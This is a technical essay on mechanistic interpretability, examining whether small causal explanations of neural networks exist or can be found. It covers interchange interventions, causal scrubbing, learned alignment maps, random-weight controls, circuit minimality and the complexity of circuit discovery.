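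High scores within a group can also be uninformative. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama 3.1 8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. When both cities are English-speaking, swapping the language should change nothing, so intervening on a dead neuron would also pass the test. Anyone who chooses $D$ after seeing where an explanation works can therefore make a poor explanation score well.

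Other recent work treats the score as a statistical estimate. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) averages its scores over 400 held-out swaps and gives standard errors, which for an IIA of 0.9 would be about 0.015. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation, whose guarantees hold even if the researcher watches the results come in and decides when to stop. These methods are useful, but they only make the score more precise. More trials would reduce the uncertainty about the dead neuron's score of 0.905 without lowering it.

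IIA also discards information about how a swap fails. In one trial from *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, a model had to give the larger of 12 and 61. The experimenters replaced an internal vector at the position of the 12 with the one from a prompt that had 99 in that position. If the vector represented the first number, the answer should have changed from 61 to 99, but the model answered 12. This counts as a failure under IIA, just as a random answer would. Plausibly, the swap made the model choose the first number without changing that number's value. If so, the failure is evidence for a better hypothesis about the model's algorithm.

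Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without naming either network's algorithm. Two networks share an interpretation if every possible implementation of one network's algorithm is also an implementation of the other's. To estimate this, they generate variants of each network and compare their internal representations. They tested the method on transformers hand-coded to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The average similarity score was 0.43 among four algorithms that sort the numbers, and 0.01 between those and two algorithms that count them. They also found that a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters shares an interpretation with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on the task of working out who receives an object in a sentence.

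This would be useful against an impossibility theorem, because a short explanation of the small model would carry over to the large one. But it can't establish that a short explanation exists, since two networks might share an algorithm that nobody could follow.

### What a theorem has to fix

The first thing to settle is the pass mark, which is meaningless without a distribution over inputs and swaps. The claim that no small algorithm has an IIA above 0.9 on the equality task with numbers from 1 to 20 is false for any network that solves the task and has a dead neuron. Geiger and colleagues' general definition of approximate abstraction makes the choices explicit: a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average or the worst case. A score on ordinary inputs may not hold on unusual ones.

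The theorem must also specify which interventions count. In the strictest version, the algorithm has to match the network under every possible assignment of values to its variables. Most experiments use only what Sutter and colleagues call input-restricted interventions, whose values come from running the network on real inputs. This restriction is reasonable because an arbitrary activation may not correspond to any value of $L$. But it also makes explanations easier to find, so an impossibility theorem about arbitrary interventions could hold for a network that has a perfect explanation under input-restricted ones.

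It also matters whether researchers may change several places at once. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interventions systematically miss causes that come in pairs. If two attention heads each carry enough information to produce the answer, changing either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters.

The theorem would also have to specify what can be a variable. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, list neurons, attention heads, whole layers and subspaces among the usual candidates. A set of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets, and there are infinitely many subspaces. The choice can determine whether a perfect explanation exists. The network with neurons $p$ and $q$, for example, has one in terms of subspaces but none in terms of those two neurons. A theorem about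 neurons would not apply to most current research. But Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible change of coordinates is allowed, almost any algorithm fits almost any network, so $M$ needs some limit.

The theorem also has to exclude the trivial model. Otherwise, every behaviour with a short description has a short causal explanation, at least wherever the network behaves as described. The trivial model is often short enough to follow, unlike the full list of weights, but it leaves out everything of interest.

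It is less obvious whether a variable must affect the output directly. Mueller looked at how Pythia 70M continues a numbered list with "4" after 1, 2 and 3. An earlier analysis had kept only features with a measurable effect on the answer, and a feature for "next number in the sequence" seemed to appear in a middle layer without any earlier cause. When Mueller looked for causes of that feature, he found earlier ones that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. Including such variables explains more but makes the explanation longer, and $k$ is supposed to govern this trade-off.

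A low IIA is harder to interpret than a high one, because it may mean only that the researcher tried the wrong alignment, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. An impossibility theorem therefore has to rule out every alignment in $M$.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposes a rival test, which treats an explanation as a claim about which activations can be replaced without affecting the network's behaviour. The researcher replaces activations with ones from other, randomly chosen inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

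In the same base (3, 3, 5, 6), the first pair matches, so the activation for $L$ may come from any input whose first pair matches, such as (7, 7, 1, 2). The activation for $R$ may come from any input whose second pair also differs, such as (8, 4, 2, 9). Everything the explanation treats as irrelevant gets random values. The network should still output False. An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and checks for the predicted effect, whereas causal scrubbing keeps every variable at its original value and checks that the behaviour stays the same.

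These tests can disagree completely. Suppose the network implements the correct algorithm, but someone proposes one with $Z = (L \ne R)$, which gives the wrong answer on every input. The proposed algorithm has an IIA of 0 but passes causal scrubbing perfectly because, as Geiger and colleagues note, the procedure uses it only to choose which inputs to sample. Swapping True and False in the last step doesn't change that choice.

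Comparing the outputs on a few ordinary inputs would expose this mistake, but others are harder to catch. A network might store $L$ twice and output False whenever the copies disagree, which they never do on a real input. An algorithm that counts the first pair as equal if either copy is True would be right on every input. It would also pass causal scrubbing, which always gives both copies the same value. An interchange intervention on one copy can make the copies disagree, and then the algorithm sometimes predicts True when the network outputs False.

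Causal scrubbing can also be the stricter test. Suppose the network stores $L$ and $R$ once each, along with two copies of $x_1$, and outputs False whenever the copies disagree. The proposed explanation is that only $L$ and $R$ matter. Interchange interventions on $L$ and $R$ don't change the copies, so the IIA is 1. Causal scrubbing gives the copies random values because the explanation treats them as irrelevant. In the version Geiger and colleagues write out, each copy's value comes from a separate random input. With numbers from 1 to 20, the copies disagree 19 times in 20, so the network outputs False almost every time and the explanation fails. If both copies came from the same random input, the explanation would pass.

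*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) also finds that each of these tests, and a third called locally consistent abstractions, accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. So a proof that no small explanation survives causal scrubbing would not show that none has a high IIA, or vice versa. Interchange interventions are closer to the idea that a causal explanation predicts the effects of changes. But someone who claims that only $L$ and $R$ matter should arguably have to show that the rest doesn't, and causal scrubbing tests this more directly. A sceptic could demand that explanations pass both tests. That would make an impossibility theorem easier to prove, but the theorem would then count a network as inexplicable even if it had an explanation with a perfect IIA.

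## Which mappings between network and explanation may be used

A change of coordinates revealed the correct explanation of the network with neurons $p$ and $q$, but a more cleverly chosen one can make a wrong explanation pass the same test.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example based on the equality task. Their network computes $L$, whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer $Z$ from all four inputs in a single step. It outputs $Z$ and ignores $L$. Since it never computes $R$, the explanation "compute $L$ and $R$, then compare them" is wrong. But now describe the network's state using $L$ and a new variable

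$$R' = (L = Z).$$

$R'$ equals $R$ on every input, because $Z$ is True exactly when $L$ and $R$ agree. The new description loses no information, since $L$ and $R'$ together determine $Z$. For the base (3, 3, 5, 6), $L$ is True and $Z$ is False, so $R'$ is False. If you swap in the source's $L$, which is False, and hold $R'$ at False, $Z$ becomes True. The network then outputs True, which matches the algorithm's output. Every other swap works too, so the wrong explanation has an IIA of 100%, even though the comparison is made by the change of coordinates and never by the network.

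### Any algorithm fits any network that solves the task

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists very generally. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that you could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations. They prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if weights and activations are exact real numbers.
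3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output. A language model may have a few tokens it can never output, but this seems to be rare.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Given these, every algorithm that solves the task is a distributed abstraction of the network, at least for swaps whose values come from real inputs.

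By assumption 2, the activations at a layer identify the input, so the proof can construct a map that converts them into coordinates that each contain the input's number. The coordinate for $L$ then holds enough information to work out $L$, along with everything else about the input. After a swap, this coordinate holds the source's number and the others hold the base's. No real input produces that mixture, so the proof can have the map convert it back into activations that no input produces and that make the network output what the algorithm predicts. Assumption 3 guarantees that such activations exist, and each mixture can have its own because there are only countably many mixtures and uncountably many suitable activations. Without a swap, the coordinates convert back into the original activations and the network gives its own answer, which must therefore already be right.

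So the map contains the algorithm's answers, and the network contributes little more than a supply of activations that lead to True and others that lead to False. (Real computers round their numbers, so the supply is finite. But a vector of 1,000 16-bit numbers has $2^{16{,}000}$ possible values, which is plenty for any test anyone will run.)

This defeats an impossibility theorem that puts no limit on $M$. The shortest algorithm for the task is among those that fit the network, so if it has at most $k$ bits, a small explanation exists with no error. Excluding the trivial model, whose only variable holds the whole answer, doesn't help, because algorithms with many intermediate variables also fit the network. If the behaviour has no algorithm that short, Rao's argument already rules out an exact explanation, and requiring the explanation to be causal adds nothing.

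### What happens when researchers learn the map

An existence proof doesn't show that anyone would find one of these maps. In practice, researchers look for maps with distributed alignment search. They choose a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. For each training pair, they run the algorithm with the swap to get a target output, then make the same swap in the network using the map's current coordinates. Gradient descent adjusts the map to make the target more likely. The researchers then measure IIA on new pairs.

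The targets come from the algorithm, so a flexible enough map could learn the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they are and searched for the best ones to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, in effect a rotation. The most flexible map is a RevNet, a small neural network that can also run backwards.

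They first trained MLPs with three layers of 16 neurons on the equality task. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm that computes $L$ and $R$ fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer keeps them separate there. The fall disappeared with RevNet maps. RevNet maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on MLPs with random weights, which can't do the task.

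Another of their experiments is more worrying because the right answer was known. The task was to say whether $x_3 = x_4$ and at least one of two other pairs also matches. One algorithm checks $x_3 = x_4$ together with each of the other pairs, and answers True if either check succeeds. A second checks $x_3 = x_4$ once, and separately checks whether either of the other pairs matches. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. With linear maps, each network's own algorithm scored perfectly in the layer they had trained, while the other algorithm scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With the more flexible RevNet maps, both algorithms had perfect or nearly perfect scores in both networks. Researchers already knew that several explanations can fit one network, but here the scores with RevNet maps no longer showed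 a real difference that was clear with linear maps.

On the equality task, the algorithm that copies $x_1$ stayed near 50% accuracy with all three kinds of map, including RevNets. A perfect map exists for it according to the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason it wasn't found. No two of 1,280,000 random inputs had the same activations, so the information about $x_1$ was probably still there. But in the last layer, the smallest distance between the activations of two inputs with the same $L$ and $R$ was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in $L$ or $R$. A map trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those swaps, but one trained on 1,280,000 couldn't get above 55% on its own training data. They conclude that the RevNet was probably too small to represent the map in the proof.

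They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, Kristi gives it away, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver is the first or second of the two friends. RevNet maps got a near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

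The untrained models can't do the task, which violates the theorem's fifth assumption. They can still score well because every trial includes a swap, which lets the map insert the answer. If you swapped a value between a prompt and itself, the map and its inverse would cancel out and the untrained model would give its usual useless answer. Adding such trials would expose an untrained model, but not a trained one that uses a different algorithm.

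### Accepting the maps and asking for prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that these networks implement these algorithms. On their view, a causal explanation shows what would happen if things were different and how to control the outcome. The maps in the proof do this perfectly, and let you change one variable while leaving the others alone. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. They answer that a network can implement an algorithm without this explaining much.

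Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation should also predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If she does this by computing $L$ and $R$ and comparing them, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. A map built only to fit the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They also cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

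One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports them. In the main Pythia experiment, the same names appeared in the training and test sentences. When the test sentences used entirely different names, the RevNet map failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. (Geiger, Harding and Icard go too far, though, when they say that RevNets couldn't learn the maps. That was true of the algorithm that copies $x_1$, but RevNets learned maps for the others easily.)

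On the impossibility claim, anyone who gives this reply concedes that small causal explanations exist wherever there is a short algorithm. Requiring an explanation to work on new inputs doesn't exclude the rigged maps, because the theorem applies even if $D$ contains every possible text, so some map works on the new names, the arrows and everything else. The maps that fail are those fitted to a limited sample. A sceptic could still object that none of these explanations predicts anything new, but would have to prove something like "no map that this procedure learns from a million swaps keeps its accuracy on new names". That is a claim about whether researchers can find an explanation, and it needs premises about the learning procedure as well as the network.

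### Allowing only linear maps

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, on the grounds that networks represent concepts linearly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this linear representation hypothesis as

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of activations, each entry of $z(x)$ measures how strongly one feature is present, and each column of $A$ is that feature's direction. Only a few entries of $z(x)$ may be non-zero for any given input.

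Requiring the map to be linear would rule out the wrong explanation in the $L$ and $Z$ example, because "$L$ equals $Z$" is not a linear function of the two. The IIA of linear maps also seems to track what networks have learned. On the largest Pythia model, it rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but admit they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may learn a little of the task themselves.

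In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. They regard the strong version as refuted and the weak one as very hard to falsify. They also find that many papers simply assume linearity to justify their methods.

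A linear mapping can still handle some of the counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction represents the day. But a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, and a researcher can then swap the activations' components in that plane. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a truly non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

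A linear method can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers that used its activations to predict whether a piece was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. Those that predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99% accuracy.

Still, non-linear encodings are possible. A network could store two digits $a$ and $b$ in a single neuron as $10a + b$, so that 37 means 3 and 7. If the source value is 52, swapping its first digit into 37 should give 57. But a linear map can only move the neuron's value some fixed multiple of the way from 37 towards 52, and no single multiple works for every pair of numbers. A non-linear map that separates the tens from the units would work, and it would be easy to understand. Small recurrent networks,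 an older design than transformers, can learn something similar when trained to repeat a sequence. They store each symbol as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position as the vector's magnitude.

Under a theorem that allows only linear maps, the two-digit network could therefore count as inexplicable merely because non-linear maps are excluded. To apply the theorem to real transformers, a sceptic would have to show that they have no simple non-linear encodings, or present the result as a limit on linear explanations only.

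The same caution applies to failed searches. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carried digit in addition, using learned rotations on two versions of a language model. Swapping the carry produced the predicted sum in only 1 of 64 held-out trials (1.6%) for one version and 8 of 64 (12.5%) for the other. The models may represent the carry non-linearly or somewhere else, or they may not use a carry in this way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't when it adds 36 and 59.

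Some researchers restrict the maps even further. Sun and Toneva limit how much their linear maps may stretch a vector, which prevents a map from amplifying a trace too faint to matter. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses a reduced version of the network as the explanation. Each variable in the explanation is an activation that the reduction keeps, so no map is learned. This removes the risk of a rigged map, but it would also rule out explaining the network with neurons $p$ and $q$ in terms of $L$ and $R$. Each restriction makes an impossibility theorem easier to prove but less interesting.

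### Counting the map as part of the explanation

Another option is to allow any map but count its length towards $k$. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers faced the same problem with probes, the classifiers that read information from activations. A powerful probe can memorise the answers, so some researchers measured the total description length of the probe and its errors.

If $A$ is the algorithm and $\phi$ the map, the impossibility theorem would then say that

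$$|A| + |\phi| > k$$

for every pair that meets the error tolerance. This is a claim about total description length, and the map can easily be the larger part. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, a single direction at 16 bits per entry takes 65,536 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. "Find the state, then find its capital" takes a few hundred bits, before you add the table of cities and states. If $k$ is supposed to measure what a person has to understand, it seems harsh to charge for all those digits, since nobody needs to read them to follow the explanation. But if they cost nothing, a map could hide the whole computation in them.

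For any finite set of inputs, a short program can generate the map in the theorem's proof, even though the map looks like an enormous table. The program finds which inputs the swapped values came from, runs the algorithm to get the predicted output, and then tries out activations in the network until some unused ones produce that output. Besides the network's weights, it needs only the algorithm, the list of inputs and this procedure. So if $|\phi|$ is Kolmogorov complexity and the weights don't count toward the program's length, the rigged map is only a little longer to describe than the algorithm and the inputs. If those are short, the impossibility theorem is still false.

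One way to close the loophole is to add the weights to the map's length whenever the map consults them. A rigged map for the largest Llama 2 could then be up to 1.1 trillion bits long, no better than using the weights themselves as the explanation. The other way is to measure the map by how much computation it does. This is closer to what Sutter and colleagues did when they varied the size of their RevNets, and their results suggest that it measures something real. Early in the training of the largest Pythia model, only their bigger RevNets fitted it almost perfectly, but later in training, RevNets with one or two layers did too. A theorem along these lines would have to show that every short algorithm needs a complicated map. The lower bounds from Rao, and from Suzuki and Wang, don't show this, because they limit only how short an account of the outputs can be.

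### Testing against random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They randomised all the weights of BERT, a language model, and gave it 300 film reviews. A simple probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive.

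They propose repeating every analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, and counting a finding only if it beats the result from that copy. When they applied this test to probing, it eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. They call the test "a very low bar" and recommend also testing explanations against other plausible accounts of what the network computes.

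This control changes the meaning of ε, because an explanation now needs a higher IIA than the same kind of map achieves on a random network. If the maps are very flexible, even a completely correct explanation can fail this test. For example, an eight-layer RevNet gets a near-perfect IIA on an untrained Pythia model, so no explanation of the trained model can do noticeably better. With unrestricted maps, the impossibility theorem is false whenever a short algorithm exists, but adding this control can make it true of every network, however easy the network is to explain.

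The control is only informative if the maps fail on random networks, as the RevNets did when the test sentences used new names. Even then, it can't detect a map that makes one working algorithm look like another. The networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a known algorithm are a better test for this, because under a suitable class of maps the right algorithm should score high and its rival lower. Linear maps passed this test and RevNets failed it, although only on small MLPs.

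## Minimality, and whether a small explanation exists or can be found

Researchers who distrust learned maps can instead look for a circuit, a subset of the network's own components that still produces a behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off. Each part of the explanation is then a part of the network, and the explanation's size is the number of components in the circuit. The sceptic's claim becomes that no circuit with at most $k$ components reproduces the behaviour.

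People who study circuits usually want "minimal" ones. The word has several meanings, and only one of them matters for this claim.

### Three kinds of minimality

Suppose a network has five nodes and answers yes when their contributions add up to at least 6. On a particular input, the contributions are:

| Node | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 14, so the network answers yes. Removing a node sets its contribution to zero, and a circuit is sufficient if the remaining contributions still add up to 6 or more.

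- A minimum circuit has the fewest nodes of any sufficient circuit. Here it is A alone.
- A subset-minimal circuit contains no smaller sufficient circuit. B and C together are an example, because they total 6 and either one alone gives only 3.
- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one node that is known to be indispensable to it. A, B, D and E together qualify, because they total 11 and removing A leaves 5. The other three nodes are dead weight.

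An existence theorem must concern the minimum circuit, because "no circuit with at most $k$ nodes is sufficient" means the same as "the minimum circuit has more than $k$ nodes". A large subset-minimal circuit is no evidence for this. For example, someone who found that B and C together produce a behaviour, and that neither can be removed, might conclude that the behaviour needs two nodes when A can produce it alone. Refuting the theorem takes only a sufficient circuit with at most $k$ nodes, even if some of those nodes are unnecessary.

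*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) adds local minimality, which requires only that removing any single component breaks the circuit. For example, suppose three nodes carry $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the output combines them by exclusive or, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working. A researcher who tests components one at a time will therefore keep a useless pair, much as Mueller warned that single interventions miss causes that come in pairs.

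Node counts are a crude measure of an explanation's length. Ten thousand neurons that all do the same thing have a short description, while ten neurons with thousands of weights each may need a long one. So even a proof that a network has no small circuit would not rule out a short explanation of another kind.

### How hard small circuits are to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits in MLPs, with each neuron as a node. In their basic problem, an algorithm receives an MLP, one input and a limit $u$. It must either find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output on that input as the whole network, or report that none exists.

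They prove that this problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because running a proposed circuit is a quick way to check it. It is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size) unless P = NP, which few theorists expect.

If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which theorists believe is even harder. Running the circuit once is no longer enough to check it, because a disagreement could occur on any input, and 100 binary inputs have $2^{100}$ combinations. The one-input version translates efficiently into a satisfiability problem, which existing solvers often handle well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues don't expect this for the all-inputs version. They suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains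 why some circuits look faithful on a dataset and then fail elsewhere.

In theory, though, NP-completeness is not much of an obstacle to finding small circuits. A network with $n$ neurons has at most about $n^u$ sets of $u$ neurons to try, which is polynomial in $n$ if $u$ is fixed, and the template does fix $k$. But in practice there are too many sets to try, since a network with a million neurons has about $4 \times 10^{101}$ sets of 20.

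What matters is whether the exponent has to grow with $u$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time

$$F(u) \cdot n^{c},$$

where $c$ is the same for every $u$. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, contrasts two problems about graphs. One, vertex cover, takes about $2^k$ times a fixed power of $n$. For the other, clique, the obvious method takes about $n^k$. (An instance of clique is to find $k$ people in a social network who all know each other.) With $k = 10$ and $n$ equal to a million, $2^k$ is about a thousand and $n^k$ is $10^{60}$.

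Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable unless clique is. This holds even if the parameters include the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the circuit's size, depth and width. Looking only for small circuits in shallow networks therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

They also studied a version closer to an interchange intervention. The task is to choose a few neurons so that, when these take their activations from one input and all the others take theirs from a second input, the network gives its output for the first input. This too is NP-complete and, under the same kind of assumption, not fixed-parameter tractable.

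Accepting approximate answers helps less than one might hope. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, and schemes that get arbitrarily close to it given more computing time. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may sometimes fail or run slowly. But ruling out schemes that get arbitrarily close doesn't by itself rule out an algorithm whose circuits are never more than, say, three times the minimum size, which would be good enough for most people who want an explanation.

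Quasi-minimal circuits, by contrast, are easy to find for a single input. Put the neurons in any order and keep only the first $m$ of them. Keeping all of them works and (normally) keeping none fails, so somewhere in between there is a point where adding one neuron turns failure into success. Binary search finds such a point. In the five-node network, take the order E, D, C, B, A:

1. Keeping the first two nodes gives a total of 2, which fails.
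2. Keeping the first three gives 5, which fails.
3. Keeping the first four gives 8, which works.

The result is the circuit E, D, C, B, in which B is indispensable. The method would need only about 20 tests for a million neurons. However, it missed the one-node circuit, and the order of the neurons determined what it found.

Adolfi and colleagues think existing tools succeed in much the same way. A well-known automated method goes through components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it shouldn't be expected to find minimum circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones.

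### Small circuits can exist where nobody can find them

The difficulty of finding small circuits is not evidence that they are absent. If no MLP had one, the search problem would be trivial, because an algorithm could always answer "none". The problem can only be hard if some networks have small circuits, others don't, and the two kinds are difficult to tell apart.

Hardness results also concern methods that must work on every network. They don't rule out a lucky guess about one network, and for a single input anyone can confirm such a guess by running the circuit. Complexity classes describe how the required computation grows as problems get larger without limit, so they strictly imply nothing about one model of fixed size.

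These proofs cover all MLPs, including ones whose weights encode a difficult puzzle, which training may never produce. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Part of their evidence is that existing heuristics disagree with one another and often return unfaithful circuits, but this could equally be a fault of the heuristics. A sceptic would want a proof that the search is hard for typical trained networks. Cryptographers assume average-case hardness for specially built functions, such as pseudorandom functions, but nobody has a comparable assumption for networks trained on text.

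The results apply to transformers only because transformers contain MLPs. Setting every attention head's output to zero leaves a stack of MLPs, so a method that found neuron-level circuits in every transformer would also have to find them in the difficult MLPs. The proofs don't use attention or anything about language.

The complexity results also make the sceptic's case harder to prove. Presenting a small circuit proves that one exists, at least for a single input. But if NP differs from coNP, as most theorists believe, some networks have no small circuit and no short proof of that fact. A general theorem about transformers might avoid this problem by using a property they all share, but checking networks one by one might not.

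### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some claims about hard problems lost their foundation in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$. The new algorithms need only about

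$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, and this exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$.

The refutation doesn't affect the NP-hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues, because they need only P ≠ NP and the new running time is far from polynomial. The same goes for the all-inputs version, although the claim that it has no efficient translation into satisfiability also requires NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ to be different. Ruling out randomised algorithms also requires assuming that randomness doesn't make NP-complete problems easy. The refutation doesn't affect either of these extra assumptions.

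W[1]-hardness rules out fixed-parameter tractability only if FPT ≠ W[1], meaning that clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. Nobody knows how to derive this from P ≠ NP, and the lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* state that the theory has to assume something stronger. ETH was strong enough, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*, by Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum, studies the link between ETH and FPT ≠ W[1]. Without ETH, that argument for FPT ≠ W[1] no longer works.

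The conclusion may still be true. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the failure of ETH doesn't make its implications false. According to Molter, a smaller class inside W[1], called M[1], now turns out to be fixed-parameter tractable, but FPT ≠ W[1] remains open and can be assumed separately. There are also reasons to believe it that have nothing to do with 3-SAT. It is equivalent to the claim that, for programs that can branch many ways at each step, no fixed-parameter algorithm can tell whether some branch halts within $k$ steps. It is hard to see how an algorithm could avoid trying the branches. But people felt the same way about 3-SAT, so it seems right to be somewhat less confident in FPT ≠ W[1] than before.

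A more precise bound, which relied on ETH, no longer has any support. ETH implied that no algorithm could find cliques in time $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$, so trying every set of $k$ vertices was close to the best possible. FPT ≠ W[1] is a weaker assumption and would allow an algorithm that takes $n^{\sqrt{k}}$ steps, though nobody has found one. When $n$ is a million and $k = 16$, $n^k$ is $10^{96}$ and $n^{\sqrt{k}}$ is $10^{24}$, which is less than the number of arithmetic operations used to train a large language model. Molter describes a newer conjecture, about finding cliques in a $k \times k$ grid, that would restore the old bound and also imply FPT ≠ W[1].

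For results that need a definite exponent, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and they show that many bounds based on ETH still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents. A sceptic could use the hypothesis to argue that finding circuits takes nearly exponential time, rather than just more than polynomial time. The strength of the result would depend on how much larger the problem becomes when satisfiability is translated into circuit finding. If a 3-SAT problem of size $s$ became a network with $s^2$ neurons, the hypothesis would rule out only algorithms that take $2^{N^{1/2-\varepsilon}}$ steps on a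 network with $N$ neurons.

The refutation won't help anyone find circuits in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best algorithm is the same as exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do better. Fortnow adds that the speed-up doesn't carry over to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can create too many extra variables.

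### Circuits with proofs

Most methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues show what a guarantee currently requires. They join the circuit to a copy of the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs. If the verifier succeeds, the circuit's scores stay within a set tolerance of the network's for every input in a continuous region around the sampled ones.

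They tried this on small image networks, removing components one at a time and keeping each removal that passed the test. The components were neurons for the digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the rest. The sizes are averages, and "robust" means the circuit stayed within tolerance throughout the region.

| Images | Size, sampled test | Robust, sampled test | Size, verified test | Time, verified test |
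|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits are robust by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the circuits found with sampled tests. So at least in these networks, small circuits still exist when a proof is required. Verification took longer than the sampled tests, which took less than a second.

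The same work also contains the kind of argument an existence theorem needs. A set of nodes is a blocking set if every sufficient circuit must include at least one of them. In the five-node network, A and B form a blocking set because the other three nodes total only 5. A and C form another. Every sufficient circuit must therefore contain A or B, and also A or C. The smallest set that satisfies both conditions is A alone, so a sufficient circuit needs at least one node, and A turns out to be enough.

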